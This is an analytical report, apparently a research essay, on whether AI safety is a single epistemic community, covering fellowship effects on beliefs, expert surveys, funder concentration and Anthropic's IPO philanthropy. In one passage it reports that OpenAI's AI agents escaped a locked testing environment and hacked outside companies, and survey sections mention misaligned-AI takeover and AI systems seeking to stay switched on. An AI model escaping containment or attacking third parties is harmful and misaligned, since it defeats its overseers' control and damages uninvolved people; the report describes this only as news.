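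Two years in a classroom is a much bigger experience than twelve weeks of research, but even two weeks can be enough to persuade people. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies a two-week economics course that trained almost half of American federal judges between 1976 and 1999. Business and conservative foundations paid for much of it. The organisers took judges in the order they applied, which left little room to pick those who already agreed.

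Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using other judges to account for general trends. After attending, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulators more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. The researchers could not completely rule out that judges chose to attend when their views were already shifting, and some of the effect may come from advanced courses that judges took later. Still, this is good evidence that short, donor-funded training can change what experienced professionals do.

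Many of the judges were learning a new subject, whereas MATS fellows usually arrive already interested in AI safety. The judges are therefore probably a better guide to how training affects views on narrow questions, such as which safety technique will work, than to how it affects views on the broad question of whether AI is dangerous.

### Running a near-miss study

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's admission cutoff with those just below. Her main outcome is whether they work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which a researcher can often find on LinkedIn. She would also count publications. A programme could make this comparison using its records of past applicants if they consent or it has another legal basis for using their data.

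Her design would show whether a fellowship changes careers. It leaves out beliefs, and old records seldom show what applicants thought. A study of beliefs has to begin before admission:

1. The researcher chooses a few questions and publishes them, along with the planned analysis, before seeing any data. One might be whether governments should require outside testing of AI models. Others should cover matters on which mentors disagree.
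2. Every applicant answers the questions when applying, on a separate form that nobody involved in admissions will ever see. Otherwise some will write what they think the mentors want to read.
3. After admissions, the researcher identifies the last people to get in and the first to miss out, and checks that their earlier answers were similar.
4. Both groups answer the same questions when the programme ends, and again about 18 months later. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply, so the researcher pays them.
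5. The researcher subtracts the near misses' average change from the fellows', as in the earlier comparison of groups that lost a funder with groups that kept one.

Suppose a study used the risk-ranking score from the MATS application. Fellows rise from 77 to 83, a gain of 6 points, while near misses rise from 76 to 79, a gain of 3. The training effect is the difference between these gains, 3 points. Comparing the finished fellows with the original pool, at 68.6, would show a gap of 14.4 points. Of that gap, 8.4 points were there at the start, 3 would have come without the programme, and 3 came from training.

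MATS could get a rough answer sooner by asking its summer 2026 applicants to rank the same risks again. Some may have been trying to impress MATS the first time, and their scores could fall once they have no reason to. Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission would remove much of that problem, because both groups had the same reason to impress.

### Finding the near misses at MATS

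The audit assumes that application scores can supply the cutoff, but they would not work well at MATS. In summer 2026 the skills score decided only which applicants reached the mentors, and people who barely passed had almost no chance of getting further. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the usual way. Passing the cutoff made almost no difference to whether someone became a fellow, so comparing applicants just above and just below it would reveal nothing about the training. MATS also made exceptions to the cutoff, letting 14 people through for high marks in a coding test and adding 133 whom software had recommended to particular mentors.

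People on the waiting list are a better comparison group, because mentors wanted them and most would probably have attended if there had been room. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that the ranking of the top applicants is partly luck. In three earlier cohorts, what MATS knew about applicants explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

That evidence is about ability, though, and two equally able applicants can hold different views. A mentor who interviews both might prefer the one with views closer to the mentor's own, so researchers have to measure applicants' beliefs before admission rather than assume they were the same.

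Rejected applicants also reapply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people in the summer 2026 pool, about 26%, who had applied before. Some narrowly rejected applicants will join a later cohort, and others will go to another fellowship, where they may hear the same arguments. If they do, they will end up more like the accepted applicants, and the study will underestimate the effect of training unless the researcher allows for this.

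The results of a near-miss study would apply only to applicants near the admission cutoff. Several commenters on the audit objected that a few outstanding fellows may account for most of a programme's impact, and that those people are never close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replied that such people would probably have entered the field anyway. A near-miss study also could not show how much first-choice fellows change their beliefs. They may change less because they already agree with their mentors, or more because they spend more time with them.

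### How many people it would need

A small study can easily miss a real effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the shares saying yes in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the two risks just chosen. To detect 60% against 40%, n is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. To detect 60% against 50%, it is about 385.

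For answers on a scale, researchers measure the difference between groups in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average). If d is that difference, the formula becomes n = 2 × 7.85 / d². Detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people in each group. The 8.4-point gap that existed before anyone started at MATS is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, so selection alone can easily produce a bigger difference than the shift a good study would be designed to detect.

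A formal regression discontinuity needs more people than a lottery does, because admission depends on score rather than chance, and people with higher scores may hold different views anyway. The researcher has to estimate how views change with the score on each side of the cutoff, then check for a jump between the two lines at the cutoff. Much of the data goes into estimating the lines. The researcher may also have to drop people far from the cutoff, because they are a poor guide to what happens at it.

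Estimates of the extra sample needed vary. The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog gives a multiple of 2.75 if scores follow a bell curve centred on the cutoff and 4 if they are evenly spread, assuming that the researcher can use everyone. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, found multiples of 9 to 17 in data from four education studies, mainly because researchers had to restrict the sample to scores near the cutoff.

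| Design | 60% against 40% | Shift of 0.3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 95 | 175 |
| Discontinuity, bell-curve scores | 260 | 480 |
| Discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 380 | 700 |
| Discontinuity, lowest education estimate | 855 | 1,575 |
| Discontinuity, highest education estimate | 1,615 | 2,975 |

*People needed in each group.*

MATS has had too few fellows in its history to fill even the 700 places in the middle row. Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their data, which would give a large enough sample sooner but could hide differences between them. A pooled study might find no average effect if one fellowship made people more worried about AI and another made them less worried.

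The simple comparison is feasible with MATS alone. With about 63 people on each waiting list, it would take three cohorts to find 175 near misses, or six if only half of them replied. Asking about beliefs before the programme also helps, because much of the difference between two people's later answers was already there and the researcher can subtract it. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls from 175 to 89.

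The required sample size rises again if people switch groups. If 90% of those offered a place attend, and 20% of the near misses get similar training elsewhere, the difference in training between the groups is 70 percentage points instead of 100. The study then needs about twice as many people, or 182 in each group. At a 50% response rate, recruiting them would take six waiting lists, which MATS could fill in about two years at three programmes a year.

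## Checking whether the linked groups share beliefs

Selection and persuasion could each explain agreement, but nobody has yet shown how much agreement there is. The official's ten letters show only that ten organisations favour one rule. Those organisations might disagree about almost everything else, including what the rule would achieve.

A researcher could use Haas's four criteria (shared values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim) to check whether the linked groups share beliefs. People in those groups would have to give similar answers, and their answers would have to be closer to one another's than to those of competent outsiders. Ten doctors who all think smoking causes cancer are not a school of thought, because other doctors think so too.

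### The case for one epistemic culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, make the fullest case that AI safety is a single epistemic community. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged, drawn together by effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. The merged community, they say, sustains itself through its own recruiting and research.

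They looked at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job at an AI company and keeps reading safety research on the same forums. The student never needs a grant or a fellowship, so people could come to share beliefs in ways that would not appear in funding or alumni records.

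The study has some weaknesses as evidence about beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and its methods of producing knowledge, which covers only two of Haas's criteria. Groups could fit that definition and still disagree about what makes AI dangerous and what governments should do about it. All four sites are places where committed members gather or newcomers join, so the study probably overestimates how committed members are in general. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring groups, such as AI ethics researchers, in depth, so they cannot show how distinctive the community's beliefs are.

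Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Haas's definition to a far larger group that included AI researchers, engineers, students and campaigners. He too concluded that the group had shared causal beliefs, shared notions of validity and common policy projects, such as the campaign against autonomous weapons, but he did not measure the beliefs. If both AI safety and this larger group fit the definition, the official can learn very little about her ten groups from the label.

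The field has also changed since Ahmed and colleagues studied it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI safety has responded to critics, including Ahmed, by adopting broader perspectives such as technical work on governance.

### Whom researchers have asked

Two small sets of answers give more direct evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. They were asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer looked for varied and senior people who were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, though several interviewees criticised it. The counts below show how many people expressed each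 view, and the rest did not necessarily reject it.

The other, more recent set comes from February 2026, when the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk surveyed the people who planned to attend. Of those, 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

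| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed, then circulated memos promoting one of the views the survey later found. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Neither could prove their case, because nobody had asked the attendees the same questions earlier.

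The critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. If that is right, their agreement is weak evidence about the rest of the field, but any disagreement is more informative because people chosen for similar views should disagree less than the field as a whole.

Earlier surveys had similar limits. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people who were sent its two questions, with the caveat that people's views may have affected whether they replied. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, drew on responses from about 125 alignment researchers. None of these surveys sorted people by who funded or trained them.

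### Values

Because values are easiest to see when people have to choose, a researcher could ask members of each subcommunity and a group of outsiders to divide an imaginary budget between preventing extinction, preventing an AI-backed dictatorship and reducing the harms that AI already causes. If the linked groups divided the money similarly and the outsiders divided it differently, the groups would meet the criterion. Nobody seems to have tried this.

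Most of the evidence concerns values so general that people outside the linked groups share them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and other experts.

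*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. So at least 57% agreed without having heard of the term. Anyone who had been through an AI safety fellowship would almost certainly know it, so most of these people came to their view some other way.

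In the summit survey, attendees rated whether several causes should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They largely agreed that more should go to preventing people from using AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 wanting more and an average of +0.78. For preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, the average was −0.14. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving this cause more, while those who expected AGI later wanted to give it less. Some of the latter may think the problem is important but already well funded. The attendees clearly share a concern about catastrophe, but they disagree about which catastrophic risks need more resources.

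### Beliefs about how AI causes harm

People who share causal beliefs should expect similar harms, by similar routes and with similar probabilities. The summit attendees come closest to agreeing on timing, with half of them expecting AGI between 2031 and 2036. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the middle half of answers to a related question ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. That question was about the full automation of work, which is a higher bar, and AI has advanced a great deal since the survey. But those differences probably don't account for a gap this large, so short timelines do seem to set the summit attendees apart.

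Its members agree much less about the probability of catastrophe. Their answers have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, close to the 26 they would have if spread evenly between the lowest answer, 5%, and the highest, 95%. People with shorter timelines tend to give higher probabilities, but the correlation is only −0.25. Timelines therefore account for about 6% of the variation, so people who agree on timing can still disagree widely about risk.

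A comparison with outsiders puts this spread in proportion. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean probability of 14.4% for human extinction within 100 years. The summit mean was 34.1%, for a broader outcome that included permanent disempowerment. Suppose that the two groups were the same size and that answers varied as much in one as in the other. The variance within each group would be 24.2², or about 586. The variance between the groups would be half the difference in means, squared:

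((34.1 − 14.4) / 2)² ≈ 97.

Group membership would then account for 97/(97 + 586), or about 14%, of the variation in answers. The other 86% would come from disagreement between members of the same group.

Prominent people differ at least as widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (more than 80%), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (50%), and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (10–25%). Some of the difference may arise because people define "doom" differently and many give no date.

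The experts in the FAR.AI interviews also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the standard account in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different.

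They also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. David Krueger, an academic, found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having superhuman AI running out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, expected the change to take between several months and a couple of years. The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected and concluded that the field is more divided than it looks from outside.

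The official's ten groups could therefore support testing for different reasons. One might want to catch an AI that is hiding its intentions, and another might want to stop criminals from getting help with a weapon, so they would probably want different tests.

### What counts as good evidence

A researcher could check the third criterion by giving the same few studies to people from every subcommunity and asking how far each study should change a reader's mind. Bo and colleagues did something similar for one type of evidence. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 people. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 worked on ethical theory or similar questions.

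Researchers in all these areas wanted more evidence about how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods of studying people produce valid results. Technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and to work with other disciplines less often. Many respondents may have no tie to Coefficient Giving or MATS, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and 71% of respondents worked in universities. Still, if discipline shapes what people accept as proof, sharing a funder may do little to help a technical group and a governance group agree on what counts as proof.

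Published work shows what researchers do, which may differ from what they think they should do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot check of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external adversarial testing of its main claim. One person did all the coding, and the paper proposes a code of research standards, so its author had some reason to look for gaps. Even if the pattern holds, the reason could be that these researchers think independent checks are unnecessary, or just that nobody funds them.

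Co-authorship is another clue, because people who write a paper together have to agree on what goes into it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It finds that 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher are with another safety researcher. The study's other percentages imply that random pairing would give about 38%. The figure rises to 83.5% when the 400 authors with the most ties are removed, so the cohesion does not depend on a few well-connected people.

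This is good evidence of a close-knit research community, but it has gaps. The percentages appear to leave out people who published on both safety and ethics, about half of the authors in the network. The sample also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the field's argument takes place. And because the study treats safety as one category, it cannot show whether alignment researchers, evaluators and governance scholars write with one another.

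### What they want governments to do

The summit attendees broadly agreed on something close to the official's testing rule. Many argued in memos for the event that voluntary safety commitments needed independent oversight and more transparency. They favoured advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States as the kinds of work that most needed extra resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, although some may have thought it had enough money already.

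There is less agreement on whether to slow AI development or work with the companies doing it. Some of FAR.AI's interviewees thought the field had made a mistake by supporting the leading AI companies, because this encouraged them to race. Others thought the mistake was calling for a pause. A comment under *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the LessWrong version of the interviews, suggests that some of these people were complaining about each other. It describes one camp that wants more independence from the companies and more attention to policy.

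Open letters show a similar split. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that some leading researchers signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, but that Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so. The company heads did sign the statement on extinction, which asked for no restrictions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The different signatories suggest that people who worry about extinction disagree about how to prevent it.

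### Do positions follow the funder?

If funders shape policy views, groups that depend on Coefficient Giving should hold different views from groups that depend on Jaan Tallinn, directly or through SFF. Tallinn has said he wants restrictions on AI that include speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, certification of data centres, and off-switches. A researcher could record what share of each group's budget comes from each donor, and the group's position on a pause, cooperation with AI companies, and binding law. It would be best to compare campaign groups with each other and research groups with each other, because campaign groups are more likely to demand a law whoever funds them.

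The two sets of grantees overlap too much to compare easily. Of the five organisations in the earlier table of funders, only the London Initiative for Safe AI had no listed funding from Tallinn. Some grantees also have no position to record. Epoch AI, for example, describes its mission as building a better shared understanding of AI.

The advocacy group Encode is a clearer case. Encode's *Donate* lists SFF and the Future of Life Institute among its funders, but not Coefficient Giving. The group campaigns for binding law, as one would expect from Tallinn's priorities. Encode says it helped pass an Illinois law requiring outside audits of AI companies' safety practices, and it lists New York's RAISE Act among its successes.

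The funders' preferences seem to matter less when groups decide whether to work with companies. Epoch AI, which both Coefficient Giving and Tallinn support, has done paid work for Google DeepMind. SFF also recommended money for METR, which tests the most advanced models. Tallinn evidently does not require his grantees to avoid working with the industry he wants to restrain.

Even if Encode and Tallinn agreed on everything, that would not show that his money had influenced Encode, because he may have picked groups that already wanted the laws he favours. Grantees also choose their funders. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the leading AI companies, which rules out some donors who might disagree with it. Groups can also keep their views after losing a funder, as Lightcone did after Good Ventures withdrew in 2024.

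Dates would help to distinguish these explanations. If Encode supported binding law before SFF first paid it, SFF probably chose a group that already agreed with it, though Encode might have changed its position in the hope of winning the grant. If Encode's position changed soon after the payment, influence would be more likely. A researcher could find many of these dates in old web pages and submissions to legislatures. Nobody seems to have done this for the field as a whole, and one case that fits both explanations can't show which is right.

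### A letter from people on company payrolls

Grants explain much less about "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building advanced models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that by the next day the total had passed 1,200 and included senior executives.

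They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a pause.

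These people live on company salaries, and most have probably never received a philanthropic grant. Some may be fellowship alumni. Evan Hubinger, the MATS mentor at Anthropic, signed, and more than a third of Anthropic's past fellows now work for the company. But even if all of MATS's roughly 630 alumni had joined these companies and signed on the first day, about 500 signatories would not be MATS alumni. They might have attended another programme or learned from colleagues who had.

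A shared event could also have changed opinions at several companies at once. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anyone working on similar systems could have drawn the same lesson without sharing a donor or teacher. But organising such a letter probably takes more than a week, so the breach may have added signatures to a letter that was already planned.

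Employers may also have had an influence. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counts 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta in a copy of the first day's list. The remaining 18 were from other companies. Anthropic supplied almost half of the names, although Google employs far more people. Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI, or working there may make them worry. Its staff also knew that their chief executive had signed.

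*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Both could gain from an agreement that also slowed their rivals. The signatures of the 253 people at Google and Meta are therefore somewhat better evidence of independent conviction, since the post doesn't report that either company endorsed the letter. Across all companies, 267 signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some expected negative consequences for signing.

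Philanthropy played some part, because two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. SFF's money may therefore have made it easier to collect signatures. Encode says that rank-and-file employees at all the leading AI companies have also donated to it.

Comments from three of the signatories show how little they had to agree on to sign. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing down could do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

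### The verdict on each criterion

| Criterion | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Met in general terms, but many outsiders share them too | Insiders and outsiders divide a fixed budget in clearly different ways |
| Shared causal beliefs | Partly met: short timelines are common, but estimates of the danger and accounts of its cause vary widely | A larger survey finds close agreement within each subcommunity |
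| Shared tests of validity | Not shown, and probably not met across disciplines | Technical and governance researchers rate the same studies alike |
| A common policy aim | Met for independent oversight, not for a pause or for working with companies | Groups rank specific laws in the same order when each has a cost |

Since Haas required all four, the evidence does not show that AI safety as a whole is an epistemic community. A smaller network within it, such as the people who attend that summit, has a stronger claim to be one because its members share short timelines and support for outside oversight. A researcher could test that claim by putting the same questions to a broad group of outsiders, such as the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

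## Judging what changes when new funders arrive

Several donors besides Coefficient Giving expanded quickly in 2026, and in November Anthropic listed on the stock market, which left its founders and many of its 5,300 employees with far more money to give away. Some of the ten groups may soon tell the official that they no longer depend on one donor. Before she changes how she reads their letters, she needs to know what has changed besides who funds them.

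### Four tests of real diversification

1. Whose money is it? A second donor protects a group from the loss of its first only if the money starts somewhere else. Two intermediaries that pass on one person's fortune will run dry together.
2. Who chooses the recipients? If the new donor follows the advice of the old funder's staff, the same people still decide which groups exist.
3. Would one event hurt both funders? Two donors with shares in the same company may have to stop giving in the same month.
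4. Can groups that the old funder turned down now get money? If not, the field has the same groups as before, with larger budgets.

A funder can easily bring new money without new judgement, as a donor does by letting Coefficient Giving's staff decide how to spend a gift. Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, is nearly the reverse. Some of its money comes from existing funders (Moskovitz and Tallinn), but its evaluators are different.

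A researcher with application records from an old funder and a new one could count how many groups the new funder supports that the old one rejected. Suppose 100 groups apply to both and each funds 30. If the two chose independently, the new funder would pick about 9 of the 30 groups that the old one funded and 21 of the 70 that it rejected, so about 51 groups would get funding. If they chose identically, only 30 would. If the new funder picked 24 of the old one's 30 and 6 of the rest, the total would be 36.

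Some overlap is a good sign, because competent judges should recognise the same strong application, so the researcher would also need to find out what the 6 extra groups believe. If they hold the same views as the other 30, the official will get more letters making the same arguments.

### The forecasts for 2026

Manifund's bulletin forecasts what nine funders will give to AI safety in 2026.

| Funder | Forecast ($ million) | Share | Basis |
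|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 56.2% | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 350 | 19.7% | Double the rise in its reported total from January to June |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 14.0% | Estimate from its plans for all causes and grants so far |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 5.6% | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 1.7% | Middle of its planned range |
| Lightcone Commons | 20 | 1.1% | Estimate |
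| Schmidt Sciences | 20 | 1.1% | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 0.3% | Double its first half |
| BlueDot Impact | 4 | 0.2% | Its stated plan |
| Total | 1,780 | 100% | |

The squared shares add up to 0.378, so the effective number of funders would be 1/0.378, or about 2.65, up from 1.85 in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72% to 56%, although its own giving would more than double.

Almost all of the improvement comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Without them, Coefficient Giving's share would be 85%, up from 81% in 2025 on the same basis. The forecasts for both funders are shaky, because Longview's assumes that the second half of the year matched the first, and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

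| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts are right | 56% | 2.65 |
| Coefficient Giving gives $700 million | 47% | 3.19 |
| Longview directs nothing more after June | 62% | 2.34 |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing to AI safety | 65% | 2.06 |
| Longview makes half its grants as Coefficient Giving would | 66% | 2.13 |
| Longview makes all its grants as Coefficient Giving would | 76% | 1.67 |

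*In the last two rows, Coefficient Giving's share includes the Longview money that follows its judgement.*

Concentration falls from 2025 to 2026 whether Longview and Coefficient Giving are counted as one funder or two. If they judged alike and are counted as one in both years, the figure rises from about 1.4 to about 1.7, and a higher figure means less concentration. Comparing 1.67 for 2026 with 1.85 for 2025 would wrongly suggest that concentration rose, because Longview is counted separately in the 1.85.

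### Whether Longview and Coefficient Giving choose alike

The evidence on this is thin. In an October 2025 essay, Coefficient Giving wrote that it was glad Longview and AISTOF run funds and advise donors independently of it, and offered to connect donors with both. A funder may sometimes disagree with an adviser it refers people to, but it probably wouldn't refer them if it thought the adviser's choices were poor.

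Coefficient Giving and Longview share at least one grantee. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher, Tarbell. This one example doesn't show how much their other grants overlap, and outsiders can't count how often the two support the same groups because Longview reports on its private funds only to donors.

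Staff who move between funders can also bring one funder's standards to another. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving, to lead its life sciences work. Life sciences is a different field from AI safety, and one hire does not show that two funders think alike. There seems to be no public record of how many people have moved between Coefficient Giving and Longview.

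On this evidence, it is safer to treat 2.65 as an upper limit than as a best estimate. Longview could narrow the range without naming any grantee by publishing how much of its money went to groups that Coefficient Giving also funds and how much went to groups that Coefficient Giving had rejected.

### Why the largest funder asked for company

Coefficient Giving gave several reasons for wanting more donors. Some promising grants fall outside what Good Ventures will pay for. Some policy groups need donors who suit their audience, such as recognisably right-of-centre funders for a right-of-centre group or European funders for a group working on European policy. Other donors could notice what Coefficient Giving had missed. It was pleased that AISTOF had been funding technical safety work while Coefficient Giving was too slow to do so itself. It also thought the field had too little money for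 the size of the risks.

It also claimed that it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, meaning the least promising ones that Good Ventures still makes. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the essay gives no calculation and the comparison is with Good Ventures' weakest grants rather than its average ones. Part of the advantage also comes from Good Ventures' own rules. If it declines to fund excellent conservative groups, another donor can make cost-effective grants to them without any special insight.

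The kind of donor who can help also depends on why a group lacks funding. Someone who follows Coefficient Giving's recommendations can fund a group that its staff admire but Good Ventures will not fund. Only donors who get advice elsewhere or do their own research can correct for the staff's blind spots, because the staff write the recommendations.

### How a cap creates a match

Coefficient Giving also pointed out that outside money can bring in more of Good Ventures' money, because many of its top grantees limit how much of their funding can come from any one donor. A group at its limit has to raise money elsewhere before it can accept more from its largest donor.

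If a group limits any one donor to a share *c* of its budget and raises *M* dollars from everyone else, the most it can take from that donor is

c / (1 − c) × M.

With a 50% cap, c/(1 − c) is 1, so each outside dollar allows one more dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose a policy institute gets $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others. Good Ventures would give more, but the institute cannot accept it. If a new donor then gives $500,000, the institute has $2.5 million from others and can take $2.5 million from Good Ventures. Its budget rises from $4 million to $5 million, though the new donor gave only half of the increase. With a cap of one third, each outside dollar would allow only 50 cents more from Good Ventures.

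This implicit match works only when the group is exactly at its cap, can use the extra money, and has a main donor willing to supply it. A group far above the cap gets no match at first. Epoch AI would have needed about $7.2 million more from other donors in 2025 to bring Coefficient Giving's share of its dated donations down from 86% to half, and none of that money would have been matched.

Good Ventures would probably have spent the matching dollar on another group or in a later year. The new donor has therefore not doubled the money available for AI safety, but has influenced which group grows, and that may be a good reason to give.

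A cap also magnifies losses. If the $500,000 donor leaves, taking a tenth of the budget, the institute must also give up $500,000 from Good Ventures to keep to its own rule, so it loses a fifth of its budget in total. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. Under these, a grantee that loses a dollar from another donor also loses the matching dollar, but it doesn't have to turn money away.

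### Anthropic's listing: promises and payments

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Most of the philanthropy people expect from the listing does not exist yet.

The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. In March, Transformer valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. Its value nearly tripled in eight months because investors paid more for the company, which supports the warning by Canelakes (2026)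 in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is more solid, since the company has already put in about 847 million shares, worth roughly $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The next threshold is about $124.50 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

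It is unclear how much of this will reach outside safety groups. Anthropic plans to keep most of its public-benefit work, including its safety research, inside the company. It suggested the fund might make large donations to traditional non-profits or pay people directly, and its main example was helping workers whose jobs AI affects. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that, unlike a private foundation, the fund has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. However, Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does.

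Employees have also pledged shares. Anthropic matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add $53 billion. At the share price used for that estimate, the fund, the staff pledges and the match were together worth about $156 billion. Adding the founders' $112 billion to that total could count some shares twice if founders have also used the matching scheme.

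| Source | Promised or set aside | Known payments to outside AI safety groups by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at the listing price, revocable | None from the pledged shares |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Shares worth about $74 billion | None |
| Anthropic's staff, with the company's match | About $76 billion, estimated | No published total |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for all causes in 2026 | About $130 million in grants announced by summer, AI safety portion unclear |
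| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million forecast for 2026 | About $177 million directed from January to June |

Limits on selling shares will delay much of this money. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule each sale in advance, and many have to wait 60 days before it goes through.

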